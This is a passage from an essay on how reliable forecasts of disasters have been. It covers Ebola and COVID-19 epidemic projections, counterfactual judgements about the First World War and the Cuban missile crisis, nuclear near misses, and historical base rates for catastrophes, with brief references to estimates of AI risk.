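By the end of August 2014, officials had reported 3,685 cases of Ebola in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a spreadsheet model to project how many more cases there would be in Liberia and Sierra Leone.

The result depended mostly on where patients spent the six days during which they could infect others. In the model, a patient at home without isolation infects 0.3 people a day, a figure that includes infections from unsafe burials. A patient in a treatment unit infects 0.02 a day, and one in safer conditions at home or in the community infects 0.03. Over six days that makes 1.8, 0.12 and 0.18 people. Meltzer and colleagues started with 10% of Liberia's patients in treatment units and 8% in safer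 conditions elsewhere, so the average patient infected about

0.10 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.18 + 0.82 × 1.8 ≈ 1.5

others, and the epidemic grew. With 25% in treatment units and 45% in safer conditions elsewhere, the average falls to about 0.65 and the epidemic shrinks.

They projected that if 70% of patients were in one of the safer settings by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January 2015. If nothing changed, the two countries would have about 550,000 reported cases by then, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. They also estimated that each month that governments delayed expanding the treatment units would roughly triple the number of new cases a day at the peak.

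Most of the 550,000 comes from compound growth. The model projected 8,000 cases by the end of September, which would reach 550,000 after a little over six doublings in the next 16 weeks. If cases had doubled every 30 days instead of every 18 or so, the total would be about 106,000. Meltzer and colleagues had checked the model against only two weeks or so of new data, and its figures were about 9% too high for Liberia and 7% too low for Sierra Leone. They suggested limiting such projections to around three months, but their own largest figure was for nearly five months ahead.

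Officials eventually recorded fewer than 30,000 cases in the three countries combined. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compares the projections with the counts for 27 December. Liberia reported 8,012 cases against a projected 226,000, and Sierra Leone reported 9,409 against a projected 7,600.

The projection for Liberia was 28 times too high, but it assumed that nobody would do anything new, and people did. The error for Sierra Leone is harder to excuse. Help arrived there too, so the count should have been lower than the projection, but it was 24% higher. Better reporting may explain part of the gap. CDC had cut its correction factor for missed cases in Sierra Leone from 2.5 to 2.0, and multiplying the projection by the old factor and the count by the new one gives about 19,000 cases for each. Even so, Sierra Leone had about as many cases with extra help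 as CDC had projected without it.

### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published projections for COVID-19 in *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020). The team adapted a simulation it had written for influenza, in which people live in households, go to school or work, and meet others nearby. It assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

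Imperial College London's Report 9, published in March 2020, projected that with no controls and no change in behaviour, 81% of people would catch the COVID-19 virus, and 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The report called this situation "unlikely" and said people would probably become more careful even if governments ordered nothing.

They also modelled two policies. Under mitigation, sick people and their households would stay at home and people over 70 would avoid contact with others, for three or four months. That would halve the deaths, to about 250,000 in Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States, but hospitals would need eight times as many intensive care beds at the peak as they could provide. Under suppression, governments would restrict everyone's contacts, and in some versions close schools, and repeat this whenever intensive care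 cases rose. Britain would then have between 8,700 and 98,000 deaths over two years, depending on which measures the government used and how early.

The British government ordered a lockdown a week later. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) counted just over 125,000 confirmed deaths in the United Kingdom after one year. More than half a million Americans had died by then.

The British toll was about a quarter of the 510,000 that critics usually quote, but it was already higher than the worst of the two-year suppression figures. So the projection closest to what Britain did was too low. This comparison is also imperfect, because the government lifted and reimposed restrictions on its own timetable and a more infectious variant appeared that winter. Ackland, Rice and colleagues (2020), in *The long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, reran the model and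 found that it would have forecast the first months well if the Imperial team had assumed that each infected person infected more others at the start. They knew this only from data that the Imperial team did not have in March. Graeme Ackland later called the model "remarkably accurate", in a commentary quoted in Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections*. His assessment, made before the second winter, was too generous.

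### Failed forecasts and unmet conditions

A conditional forecast can be tested only when its condition holds. For example, if a doctor tells a patient that he will die without an operation, her forecast fails only if he refuses the operation and lives. If he has the operation and survives, that does not show she made a mistake.

Newspapers and critics often leave out the condition on which a forecast depends. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) includes the words "without additional interventions" in the same sentence as the Ebola figures. The headline of International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) was "1.4 Million Cases Predicted By January, CDC Says", although the article gave the condition and added that CDC's director was optimistic that the worst would not happen. The Heritage Foundation's *Failures of an Influential COVID-19 Model Used to Justify Lockdowns* lists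 over 500,000 British deaths by October among the outcomes the Imperial team had forecast, but omits the assumption that nobody would react.

The Daily Economy's *Imperial College Predicted Catastrophe in Every Country on Earth* compares projected with actual deaths country by country. It notes that Taiwan never locked down and had 12 deaths, against a projected 179,000. But Taiwan had controlled its borders, quarantined travellers and traced their contacts, so its low toll is weak evidence of what an uncontrolled epidemic would have done. Sweden is a better test because its government imposed fewer restrictions than most. By the article's count, the projection for Sweden was several times too high. Many Swedes stayed at home voluntarily, which is a good reason to doubt that deaths would have reached the uncontrolled figure even without a lockdown.

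If modellers attribute every fall in infections to a change in behaviour, no result can count against their forecasts. They need a condition that other people can easily check, such as "fewer than a fifth of patients are in isolation", rather than "no change in human behaviour". Even then, a result that seems to refute a forecast may not have tested it. The model in *Modeling the Impact of Interventions on an Epidemic of Ebola* implied that better contact tracing and infection control would not be enough to stop the epidemic. The epidemic stopped, but people had also opened treatment units and made burials safer, so the claim is still untested.

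Both teams called their worst situation unlikely, but neither gave a probability. A minister could have planned around a forecast such as "a 5% chance of more than half a million reported cases" and, after many such forecasts, scored their accuracy. Some modellers tried to include people's reactions in the forecast. In the model in *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia*, for example, the rates of hospital admission and safe burial change over time.

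### The COVID-19 hubs

In April 2020, the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst started the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Dozens of teams sent it forecasts every week, and by May 2022 it had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 of the models on weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. The score penalises wide ranges and ranges that miss the result. One of the 28 was a naive forecast that deaths would stay at the latest week's level, and nine of the other 27 did no better. The Hub's combined forecast had 39% less error than the naive one. The ranges it gave as 95% likely to contain the result did so 90% of the time, for forecasts one to four weeks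 ahead. That is a good record, given that deaths depended on school openings, mask rules and millions of private decisions.

The teams' forecasts became less accurate further ahead, with about 76% more error at four weeks than at one week. Only two teams forecast all 50 states 20 weeks ahead, and their error was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week, mainly because they gave too little probability to new waves. But the naive forecast's error grew even faster, so the best model's advantage over it increased from 30% less error at one week to 43% less at four weeks.

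The combined forecast was least accurate when people most needed it, and it tended to be too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling. The Hub had asked for unconditional forecasts, but most teams made assumptions about what governments and the public would do. Only seven of the 28 models explicitly allowed for changes in social distancing and similar behaviour.

A second group, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, began making longer-range projections in December 2020. In most rounds it gave its teams four scenarios that combined two assumptions, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less infectious variant. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) examined separately whether the assumptions matched events and whether the projections were accurate when they did. People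 arguing over Ebola and *Report 9* had usually treated these as one question.

The truth fell between the organisers' high and low assumptions in 14 of the 19 pairs that could be checked. These included all eight pairs about known variants or immunity, but only six of the eleven about how many people would get vaccinated. So human choices were harder to anticipate than the biology of a virus that scientists had already studied. But the biggest problem was variants that nobody had included, which made seven of the 14 published rounds unrealistic after an average of 22 weeks. Omicron also forced the organisers to cancel another round before its release.

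Howerton and colleagues then scored only the projections from the scenarios closest to what happened, and only until a variant the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant. This left less than a third of the projections. For deaths, the combined projection had 58% less error than a naive forecast but about twice the error of the other hub's four-week forecasts, which used newer data. It projected an increase in only 24% of the periods when cases, hospital admissions or deaths were increasing. For the Delta wave of 2021, the organisers assumed roughly the right infectiousness for the variant, but the models still got the timing and size of the wave wrong. This was much closer to a failed forecast than the projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases was. The projections for the first Omicron wave, a few months later, were very good.

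How the organisers combined the models also mattered. If one model gives a range of 100 to 200 deaths and another gives 400 to 500, averaging the ends of the ranges gives 250 to 350, which is outside both models' ranges. Averaging the probabilities keeps both possibilities, as the arithmetic mean did for reference classes. The Scenario Hub averaged the probabilities after dropping the most extreme values. The combined 95% ranges contained the result about 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for a typical single model.

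### Averted or never likely

The absence of a predicted disaster is weak evidence either that the warning was silly or that it worked, though people tend to conclude one or the other. If a danger is as likely to be real as imaginary, and action would prevent a real one from causing disaster nine times out of ten, then seeing no disaster after people act lowers the chance that the danger was real only from 50% to 47%. If nobody had acted, and a real danger would then have led to disaster 80% of the time, seeing no disaster would have lowered the chance to 17%. It therefore helps to look at places where people did little, and to check whether the process behind the warning was real.

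Scientists were able to check the process behind the warning about the ozone layer. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone. In 1985 British researchers reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. Two years later, research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found that ozone dropped where a reactive form of chlorine rose. Governments then phased out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, chlorine levels peaked and began to fall, and the hole slowly started to recover. The evidence that the phase-out prevented much worse damage is therefore very strong, although nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty.

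The Year 2000 computer problem is a more doubtful example of a disaster that people prevented. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Some people predicted that power grids and banks would fail. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems, which suggests that the worst predictions were never likely. The comparison isn't perfect, because those countries depended less on computers and used some software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. The fault did cause harm in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and over 150 of them received wrong results from Down's syndrome screening. The repairs probably prevented many failures like this one, but it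 is much less clear that they prevented a catastrophe.

New Ebola cases in Liberia peaked in the week of 14 to 20 September 2014, according to *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2014), a CDC update. That was just before CDC published its projection, so the projection can't have caused the turn, although the aid that followed may have sped up the decline. Liberians may already have been isolating patients and burying the dead more safely, or the epidemic may have been spreading more slowly than the model implied. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, estimated that the treatment units alone prevented 2,244 Liberian cases between 23 September and 31 October. At the end of that period, the count was over 16,000 cases below the projection. Safer care outside the units accounts for some of the rest, but the estimates come from the same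 model as the projection, so we can't use them to work out how much of the gap was the model's own error.

A letter reproduced in *COVID-19 Milestone Series* recalculates how many people would have died in an uncontrolled COVID-19 epidemic, using later estimates of the share of infected people who die. With these estimates, projected deaths fall from about 581,000 to between 347,000 and 385,000 in the United Kingdom, and from 2.3 million to between 1.4 and 1.5 million in the United States. The original projections were too high by half or more, but the corrected death tolls are still enormous.

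People still argue over what prevented those deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have saved about 23,000 lives in England during the first wave. In GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson object that this is speculation by Ferguson's own team presented as fact. The statistician Simon Wood doubts that infections were still surging when the first lockdown began, and UnHerd (2025) cites a review which found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3% on average. If these critics are right, voluntary caution and milder rules prevented most of those deaths. That would weaken the case for lockdowns, but it would not show that people could safely have carried on as normal.

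### How far ahead a credence is worth stating

The Forecast Hub shows that an outcome can have a useful probability even when it depends on people's choices. Its combined forecast was reliable up to about four weeks ahead, except around turning points, and it was more accurate than assuming that nothing would change.

Forecasters did better over three to five months by stating the conditions their projections assumed, and the Scenario Hub's record supports using such projections with some caution. Its 95% ranges contained the outcome about 80% of the time, its projections missed most increases, and its scenarios needed replacing by about the fifth month.

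There is little other evidence. Ferguson and colleagues projected between 5,600 and 120,000 deaths over two years under suppression, across all the rates of infection they tried. The United Kingdom passed the top of that range within a year. None of these projects tested a probability for an event decades away.

Forecasts on other subjects may stay useful for longer than a few weeks. Ebola cases were doubling about every 20 days, so a model's assumptions could go out of date within a season, but in a slower process they might last for years. A forecaster who wants to look further ahead than the epidemiologists did has to explain why her assumptions will last longer than theirs. She will also have fewer chances to learn than the Forecast Hub's teams, which could compare their forecasts with the death counts every week.

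## How far human choices decide wars, and how well experts judge it

The commenter who compared AI risk to a war assumed that people's choices decide how wars turn out. Historians disagree about how far choices decide whether wars start, and they have argued about the First World War more than any other. They can't settle this by experiment, because nobody can rerun 1914 with one decision changed.

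### The July crisis of 1914

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, secured Germany's promise of support, and declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia mobilised its army to protect Serbia. Germany then declared war on Russia and France, and when German troops entered Belgium on 4 August, Britain declared war on Germany.

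People who think war was likely whatever happened in Sarajevo point to the alliances and military plans. The great powers had formed two blocs, so a quarrel between any two of them could involve the rest. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and planned to defeat France before Russia's huge army was ready. Once Russia mobilised, German generals believed that every day they waited made defeat more likely. On this view, some other provocation would have started the war if Princip had missed.

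The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2009), in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, argues that the First World War depended much more on timing. He traces it to three largely independent chains of events that changed how leaders in Vienna, Berlin and, slightly earlier, Russia saw their situation. Austrian leaders became intent on destroying Serbia, German leaders became willing to encourage them, and Russian leaders became willing to risk war to defend Serbia. Lebow thinks that if the Austrian and German changes had come even two years apart, at least one of these conditions would have been missing.

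The assassination also depended on luck. According to a review of a later book by Lebow (The Washington Times, 2014), conspirators had already thrown a bomb at the archduke that day, but he stayed in the city anyway. His driver then took a wrong turn and stopped to back up.

But an unlikely trigger doesn't make a war unlikely. Suppose Europe had ten quarrels in 1914, each with an independent 20% chance of starting a general war within a decade. The chance of at least one such war would be 89%, and still 87% without the quarrel over Serbia. The wrong turn shows only that the war might have started on another day, so Lebow needs his argument about the three chains.

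A study of assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004, described in the online magazine Broad Street Review, concluded that an assassin can change a country's direction, but usually only in an autocracy. Emperors and their ministers made most of the decisions in July 1914, so individuals may have mattered more then than they would have in a Europe of democracies. But Franz Ferdinand was only an heir, and his death mattered mainly because of how other people responded to it.

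### What an observer should have believed in June 1914

Lebow estimates that if Europe had avoided a continental war in 1914, it would have had at least an even chance of evolving peacefully over the next decade. A general who considered war almost inevitable might put the chance of one within ten years at 90%, while a diplomat closer to Lebow's view might put it at 50%. If the risk is the same every year, these figures imply annual risks of about 21% and 7%.

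On the day before the assassination, the general should put the chance of a general war by the end of 1914 at about 11%, and the diplomat should put it at about 3%. Both would expect peace that year, so the general could be right about the risk of war over the decade and still be surprised in August. Many people's surprise at the war is therefore weak evidence that it was avoidable.

The outbreak of war is also weaker evidence for the general than it seems. He had given war about three times the probability the diplomat had, so a listener who thought them equally likely to be right should now be about 76% confident in the general. If Lebow is right that the danger was unusually high around 1914, even 76% is too high, because a diplomat who had noticed the three chains coming together would have given a probability above 3% for that year and lower ones for later years.

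Informed people at the time disagreed widely about whether war was likely. Lebow writes that many military authorities and some political leaders expected a European war, while diplomats and businessmen were often optimistic because they thought trade and investment had made war irrational. Books arguing each side were bestsellers. Lebow takes this disagreement as evidence that the war was not inevitable, since causes strong enough to make it certain should have been visible beforehand. That is a good objection to putting the probability of war at 99%, but not to putting it at 70%, because many soldiers did expect war. Some of them may also have helped cause it, since a general who is sure war will come has a reason to want it before the enemy gets stronger.

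A probability of war between about a third and three quarters seems defensible for the ten years after June 1914. Anyone who gave 5% or 95% would have been claiming to know how several governments would react to events that had not yet happened.

### How the question changes the answer

*Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) tested how professional observers of world politics judge the past. It first compared their general beliefs with their opinions of "close-call" counterfactuals, which are claims that history nearly took a very different course. Experts were more likely to reject these claims if they were committed to a general law of politics and liked questions to have settled answers. For example, someone who believes that nuclear weapons prevent war between superpowers has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis nearly caused one. Lebow adds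 that such people readily accept luck as an explanation when events contradict their theory.

This is only a correlation, and the committed experts could have been right. The experiments are more informative because they varied the question while the history stayed the same. One used the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. After two weeks of negotiation and threats, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

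Looking back over the crisis, experts judged when some kind of peaceful ending had become inevitable, and how likely it had been at earlier points. They also judged when every more violent ending had become impossible, and how likely those endings had been before that. The crisis had to end one way or the other, so the two probabilities on any given date should add up to 100%, but they added up to slightly more.

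A much larger discrepancy appeared when the researchers had experts judge six specific kinds of violent ending separately instead of all violent endings together. The six differed in such things as how far the fighting spread and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. Their probabilities added up to far more than the single estimate for violence, and adding the probability of peace brought the total to well over 100%.

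An invented example illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose an expert says that on 20 October a peaceful ending was 70% likely, which leaves 30% for violence. Asked directly about violence, she says 35%. She then judges six kinds of violent ending separately, giving them 15%, 12%, 10%, 8%, 6% and 4%, which add up to 55%. She has put the chance of violence at 30%, 35% and 55% without learning anything new about the crisis.

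A likely explanation is that people look for reasons in favour of whatever they are asked about. They think of the two leaders' caution when asked how peace became inevitable, and of nervous captains when asked about a clash at sea. Each specific story also seems to them to deserve a probability of at least a few per cent, so the total across many stories is too high.

The experiment doesn't show which of the expert's three answers is best. Dividing up the alternatives can remind her of a danger she had forgotten, in which case 55% could be closer to the truth than 30%. But she can't keep both the 55% and her 70% for peace. Tetlock and Lebow recommend using general laws and imagined alternatives to check each other. They found that working through a what-if could surprise experts, but that the more effort experts put into alternative worlds, the more they risked giving too much probability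 to too many of them.

This warning applies to Lebow's own estimate for 1914, which comes from a book that imagines many alternative worlds. It also applies to anyone who calculates a p(doom) by listing ten ways AI could cause a catastrophe and adding up their probabilities. Someone who considers only how humanity could come through safely could make the opposite mistake.

### Inevitable wars and lucky escapes

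Even the people who make historic decisions have trouble judging how much those decisions mattered. Lebow and Richard Herrmann interviewed American, Soviet and European politicians, diplomats and officers who had helped to end the Cold War. Almost all believed that it had to end when and how it did. They also insisted that the parts they had worked on, such as arms control or German unification, could easily have failed without their skill and good relationships. When the interviewers pointed out that these views conflicted, the interviewees struggled to reconcile them.

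One cause is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more probable after it has happened. Lebow thinks scholarship makes the bias worse. Historians build reputations by proposing new explanations of major wars, and since nobody can rule out most of the old ones, the causes accumulate until the war seems certain. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in war, he imagines, historians might have traced the war from the Russian Revolution through the division of Europe and the arms race to two insecure leaders who took too many risks. Most of their factual claims would have been true, and readers would have found the account as convincing as today's explanations of why the superpowers stayed at peace.

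So anyone who uses a past war to show that such events are inevitable should ask whether the same causes could also have explained peace. Europe had its alliances and mobilisation plans during several crises before 1914 that did not lead to a general war. The Carnegie Council talk *Was World War I Inevitable?* similarly warns against starting from the assumption that it was. Someone who concludes that a war was bad luck should check whether other accidents could have caused it, as in the example with ten quarrels. In both cases it helps to write down a probability for each possible outcome, make them add up to 100%, and read what people predicted before they knew the result.

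### Kennedy's odds

The best-known probability for a nuclear war comes from the Cuban missile crisis. According to *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016), Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union "between one in three and even". Harvard Gazette (2007) gives the same odds but attributes them to historians looking back. The figure is usually traced to a 1965 biography by Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, who reported that Kennedy gave it after the crisis. The estimate is therefore second-hand, and Kennedy made it when he already knew that there had been no war. It is also unclear whether he meant a nuclear war or any war.

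Kennedy also lacked important information. The Harvard Gazette article reports that Americans learned decades later, at a meeting of participants from both sides, that the Soviet force in Cuba had nine tactical nuclear missiles to use against an invasion, and that its commanders could fire them without further orders from Moscow. Most of Kennedy's advisers had wanted him to bomb the missile sites and then invade. If he had agreed, the risk of nuclear war might have been much higher than he or his advisers realised.

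Other evidence suggests that Kennedy's odds were too pessimistic. The journalist Michael Dobbs, interviewed in Connecticut Public's *On The Brink* (2008), concluded from his research that both leaders were looking for a way out by the end. Kennedy knew that he was reluctant to fight but had to guess whether Khrushchev was too. Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was more confident during the crisis. According to Lebow, he argued that American military superiority left the Soviets no choice but to back down. They did back down, but Taylor's argument left out the tactical missiles.

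Expert judgement had already failed once that autumn. In a talk at the JFK Library (2007), the speaker introducing Sorensen read a passage saying Kennedy had accepted, perhaps too readily, the experts' view that putting nuclear missiles in Cuba would be inconsistent with Soviet policy. The experts may have been right about past Soviet policy, but Khrushchev chose to depart from it.

The peaceful ending is only weak evidence against Kennedy's estimate. Peace was 60% likely if the risk of war was 40%, and 95% likely if the risk was 5%, so the outcome favours the lower figure by a factor of about 1.6. Stigler finds it sobering that a leader would start a confrontation while believing the odds were so bad. Perhaps Kennedy thought accepting the missiles would be even more dangerous, or perhaps his estimate reflected how frightened he had been.

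### Do near misses show danger or safety?

People also disagree about what to learn from the many times nuclear war seemed close but did not happen. *Too Close for Comfort*, a report from the London research institute Chatham House, concludes that the world has been lucky and that individuals have prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying orders or protocol. Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that nearly all were much less dangerous than people claim, because those in charge of the weapons were careful. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, writes that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

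None of the 37 crises led to nuclear war, so most were almost certainly far less dangerous than Kennedy thought Cuba was. If each had carried a 10% risk of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding it in all 37 would have been only 2%. With a 1% risk each, that chance would have been 69%, so the record is consistent with a risk of that size, which would still be serious.

Counting near misses is less informative than it sounds, because each one is evidence of two things. It shows that something went wrong, and also that something stopped it from ending in war. Take the 12 technical incidents, which come to one every six years between 1945 and 2017. The formula that Freitas-Groff used for inventions puts the chance that the next incident causes a war at 0.5 ÷ 13, or 3.8%. Multiplying by the rate of incidents gives about 0.6% a year. Now suppose that archives reveal another 36 incidents, also harmless.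 Incidents are now four times as frequent, but the chance that any one of them causes a war falls to 0.5 ÷ 49, or 1%, and the yearly risk is about 0.7%. It has hardly changed. (Both results come mostly from the formula's starting assumption, so neither is a serious estimate of the risk of nuclear war.)

The political scientist Andrew Bennett suggests that a more complete list of close calls could help set a lower bound on nuclear risks, since secrecy must be hiding other incidents. The list gives a minimum for how often close calls happen, but not for how often they end in war, unless people also know how close each one came.

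To learn that, they have to study what stopped each incident. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported a handful of incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. If a different officer would have reported an attack and the leadership would have retaliated at once, the outcome depended on who was on duty that night. If his superiors would have waited for radar to confirm the missiles, there was at least one more safeguard after him. The incident can therefore support either Chatham House or Tertrais, depending on what the next person in the chain would have done, which is another counterfactual question of the kind that experts answer inconsistently.

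### Three invasions, then none

The German invasions of France, which a commenter used to criticise Yudkowsky's question about policies, also show how a base rate can fail. A forecaster in 1945 had one available. German armies had invaded France in 1870, 1914 and 1940, three times in about 70 years. At that rate she would expect

3/70 × 80 ≈ 3.4

invasions in the next 80 years. If invasions happen at random and the average rate stays constant, the probability of none at all is *e* raised to the power of minus the expected number, where *e* is about 2.718. This gives e⁻³·⁴ ≈ 0.03, or 3%. The 80 years passed without an invasion.

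Part of her error came from counting over 70 years that start with one invasion and end with another, which makes the rate look higher than it was. If she had started in 1815, after Napoleon's final defeat, she would have found three invasions in 130 years and expected about 1.8 in the next 80, with a 16% chance of none. That is five times her original estimate, but still a poor forecast of eight decades of peace.

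The more serious mistake was to assume that the conditions behind the rate would last. After 1945 the Allies occupied and divided Germany, and American troops stayed in the western half. France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a shared authority in the early 1950s. In 1955 West Germany joined the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), a military alliance that included France, and in 1960 France tested a nuclear weapon. A West German chancellor who wanted to invade France would have had to fight his allies' armies, and later risk nuclear retaliation.

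In 1945 the forecaster couldn't have known all this, but she could have allowed for it. Suppose she had thought it 70% likely that the victors would keep Germany too weak, or too closely tied to its neighbours, to attack, and had expected only 0.1 invasions in 80 years if they did. In the other 30% of cases she would have kept the old rate of 3.4. Her probability of no invasion would have been

0.7 × e⁻⁰·¹ + 0.3 × e⁻³·⁴ ≈ 64%.

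Nearly all of the rise from 3% to 64% comes from a forecast about what governments would choose.

She had good reason not to go much higher. After 1918 the victors had also disarmed Germany and barred its army from the Rhineland, which borders France. In 1936 Hitler sent troops back in, Britain and France did nothing to stop him, and Germany invaded France four years later. Lebow includes that decision among the points at which history might have gone differently. Saying now that peace after 1945 was bound to last is the same mistake as saying that war was bound to come in 1914.

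Credit is hard to divide between choice and structure, because people chose to build much of the structure. French and German leaders chose to share control of coal and steel partly because they knew about the three invasions and wanted no more. Lebow argues more generally that regularities in human behaviour tend to be short-lived, because people who know about them take them into account. His example is a rise in share prices each January, which investors can wipe out by buying earlier.

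But some of the change had little to do with anyone's wish for peace between France and Germany. The two countries became allies partly because both feared the Soviet Union, and Germany was divided because the powers that had defeated it quarreled. The new arrangements then limited what later leaders could do. Choices probably mattered most in the first ten years or so after 1945, when governments could still have chosen a settlement closer to that of 1919.

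## How often wars and epidemics have killed a large share of humanity

Three invasions of France were too few to support a forecast, and they all came from one rivalry. A forecaster who wants a rate for catastrophes in general can count disasters of every kind worldwide. This gives her more cases but mixes events with very different causes. Jacob Steinhardt (2023) counted disasters this way in *Base Rates for Catastrophe* to estimate the largest risks people face this century, including AI, his own field.

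### Seventeen disasters

Steinhardt wrote a program that collected death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He divided each toll by the world's population when the event began, and found 85 events that had killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Of these, 17 killed at least 1% in less than ten years.

The Black Death of 1346 to 1353 was the worst, killing 27.2% of humanity by his figures. The Plague of Justinian, in the 540s, killed 14.9%. The next three were the An Lushan Rebellion in eighth-century China (4.6%), the Second World War (3.1%) and the Spanish flu (2.2%). The other twelve each killed between 1.0% and 1.7%.

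Steinhardt writes that five of the 17 disasters were wars and four were epidemics, but his table lists five epidemics, four wars and eight famines. Although the slip doesn't change the overall rate, it matters to anyone choosing between war and pandemic as a comparison for AI, because every disaster in the table that killed more than 5% of humanity was an epidemic.

Eleven of the 17 happened after 1500, about 0.02 a year, and six of those were famines. Steinhardt thinks better food production has plausibly made famines rarer, and hopes the improvement will last. A forecaster who agrees could leave out the famines, which leaves three epidemics and two wars, or about 0.01 a year.

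The count also depends on death tolls that are often guesswork, as Steinhardt warns. Five of the eleven killed only 1.1% or 1.2% of humanity, so if historians have overestimated all the tolls by a quarter, those five fall below the threshold and the rate drops by nearly half. The older tolls are less reliable still. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, point out that the usual toll for the An Lushan Rebellion, 13 million, could be ten times too high. Scholars based it on a fall in the population recorded by the tax census, but the rebellion may also have left fewer tax collectors to count people.

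The ten-year limit excludes some enormous disasters. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that China's wars of the Three Kingdoms killed about 19% of humanity, more than the Plague of Justinian did, but over many decades. Historians often group a long series of wars under one name, so counting deaths without a time limit would make the distant past look more violent than it was. But a strict limit may split up a disaster that people at the time experienced as continuous.

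### Two rates for the loss of a tenth

Steinhardt estimates the rate of disasters that kill at least 10% of humanity at 0.002 a year, or one every five centuries. This implies a chance of about 5% in the next 25 years. He extrapolated the rate instead of counting such disasters. In his table, the frequency of disasters falls roughly in proportion to 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of humanity killed, so disasters ten times as deadly are about a tenth as frequent. He therefore divided his rate for disasters that kill at least 1% of humanity, 0.02 a year, by ten.

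A direct count gives half that. Only the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian killed at least 10% of humanity. Two such events in the 2,023 years before he wrote is a rate of about 0.001 a year, or about a 2.5% chance over the next 25 years.

The two methods disagree because Steinhardt took his frequency from the years since 1500 but his curve from the whole table. If the 1/*r* rule holds, half of the disasters that kill at least 1% should kill at least 2%, a third should kill at least 3%, and so on. The table below compares these expectations with what happened.

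| Share of humanity killed | All 17 events: expected | All 17 events: actual | Since 1500: expected | Since 1500: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2% | 8.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| At least 3% | 5.7 | 4 | 3.7 | 1 |
| At least 10% | 1.7 | 2 | 1.1 | 0 |

The rule fits the whole list fairly well because of two plagues that happened before 1500. It fits the later events less well, since none of them killed more than 3.1% of humanity. The likely reason for the difference is that the early part of the list contains too few small disasters, which makes large ones look relatively more common than they were. Historians have probably missed many early disasters that killed 1% of humanity, but they would hardly have missed one that killed 10%, at least outside the Americas.

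Steinhardt started in 1500 because earlier records are poor, which is a good reason when counting smaller disasters. For the largest ones, the longer record seems better, and it supports the figure of 0.001. Both figures are uncertain, though. If such disasters occur at random, two in 2,023 years gives a 95% confidence interval from one every 8,400 years to one every 280. The chance of one in the next 25 years could then be anywhere from 0.3% to 8.5%. If the Plague of Justinian killed 26 million people rather than 39 million, its toll falls just short of the 10% threshold and only one event remains in the count.

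The definition of a catastrophe can also change the count. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated the chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The Plague of Justinian lasted eight years, and if its deaths were spread evenly, it would fall just below that threshold, with about 9.3% of humanity killed in any five-year period.

### Heavy tails

Disasters have a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that a few enormous events account for much of the total harm. Human heights have a thin tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as average. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates the difference by imagining that Americans' heights followed the pattern of wars while their average stayed at 1.7 metres. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone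 who measured people in a random order would meet long runs of tiny ones and might greatly underestimate the average before reaching a giant.

Clauset studied 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The sizes of the larger wars fit a power law, a curve on which the chance of a war with at least *x* battle deaths is proportional to

1 / *x*^*a*.
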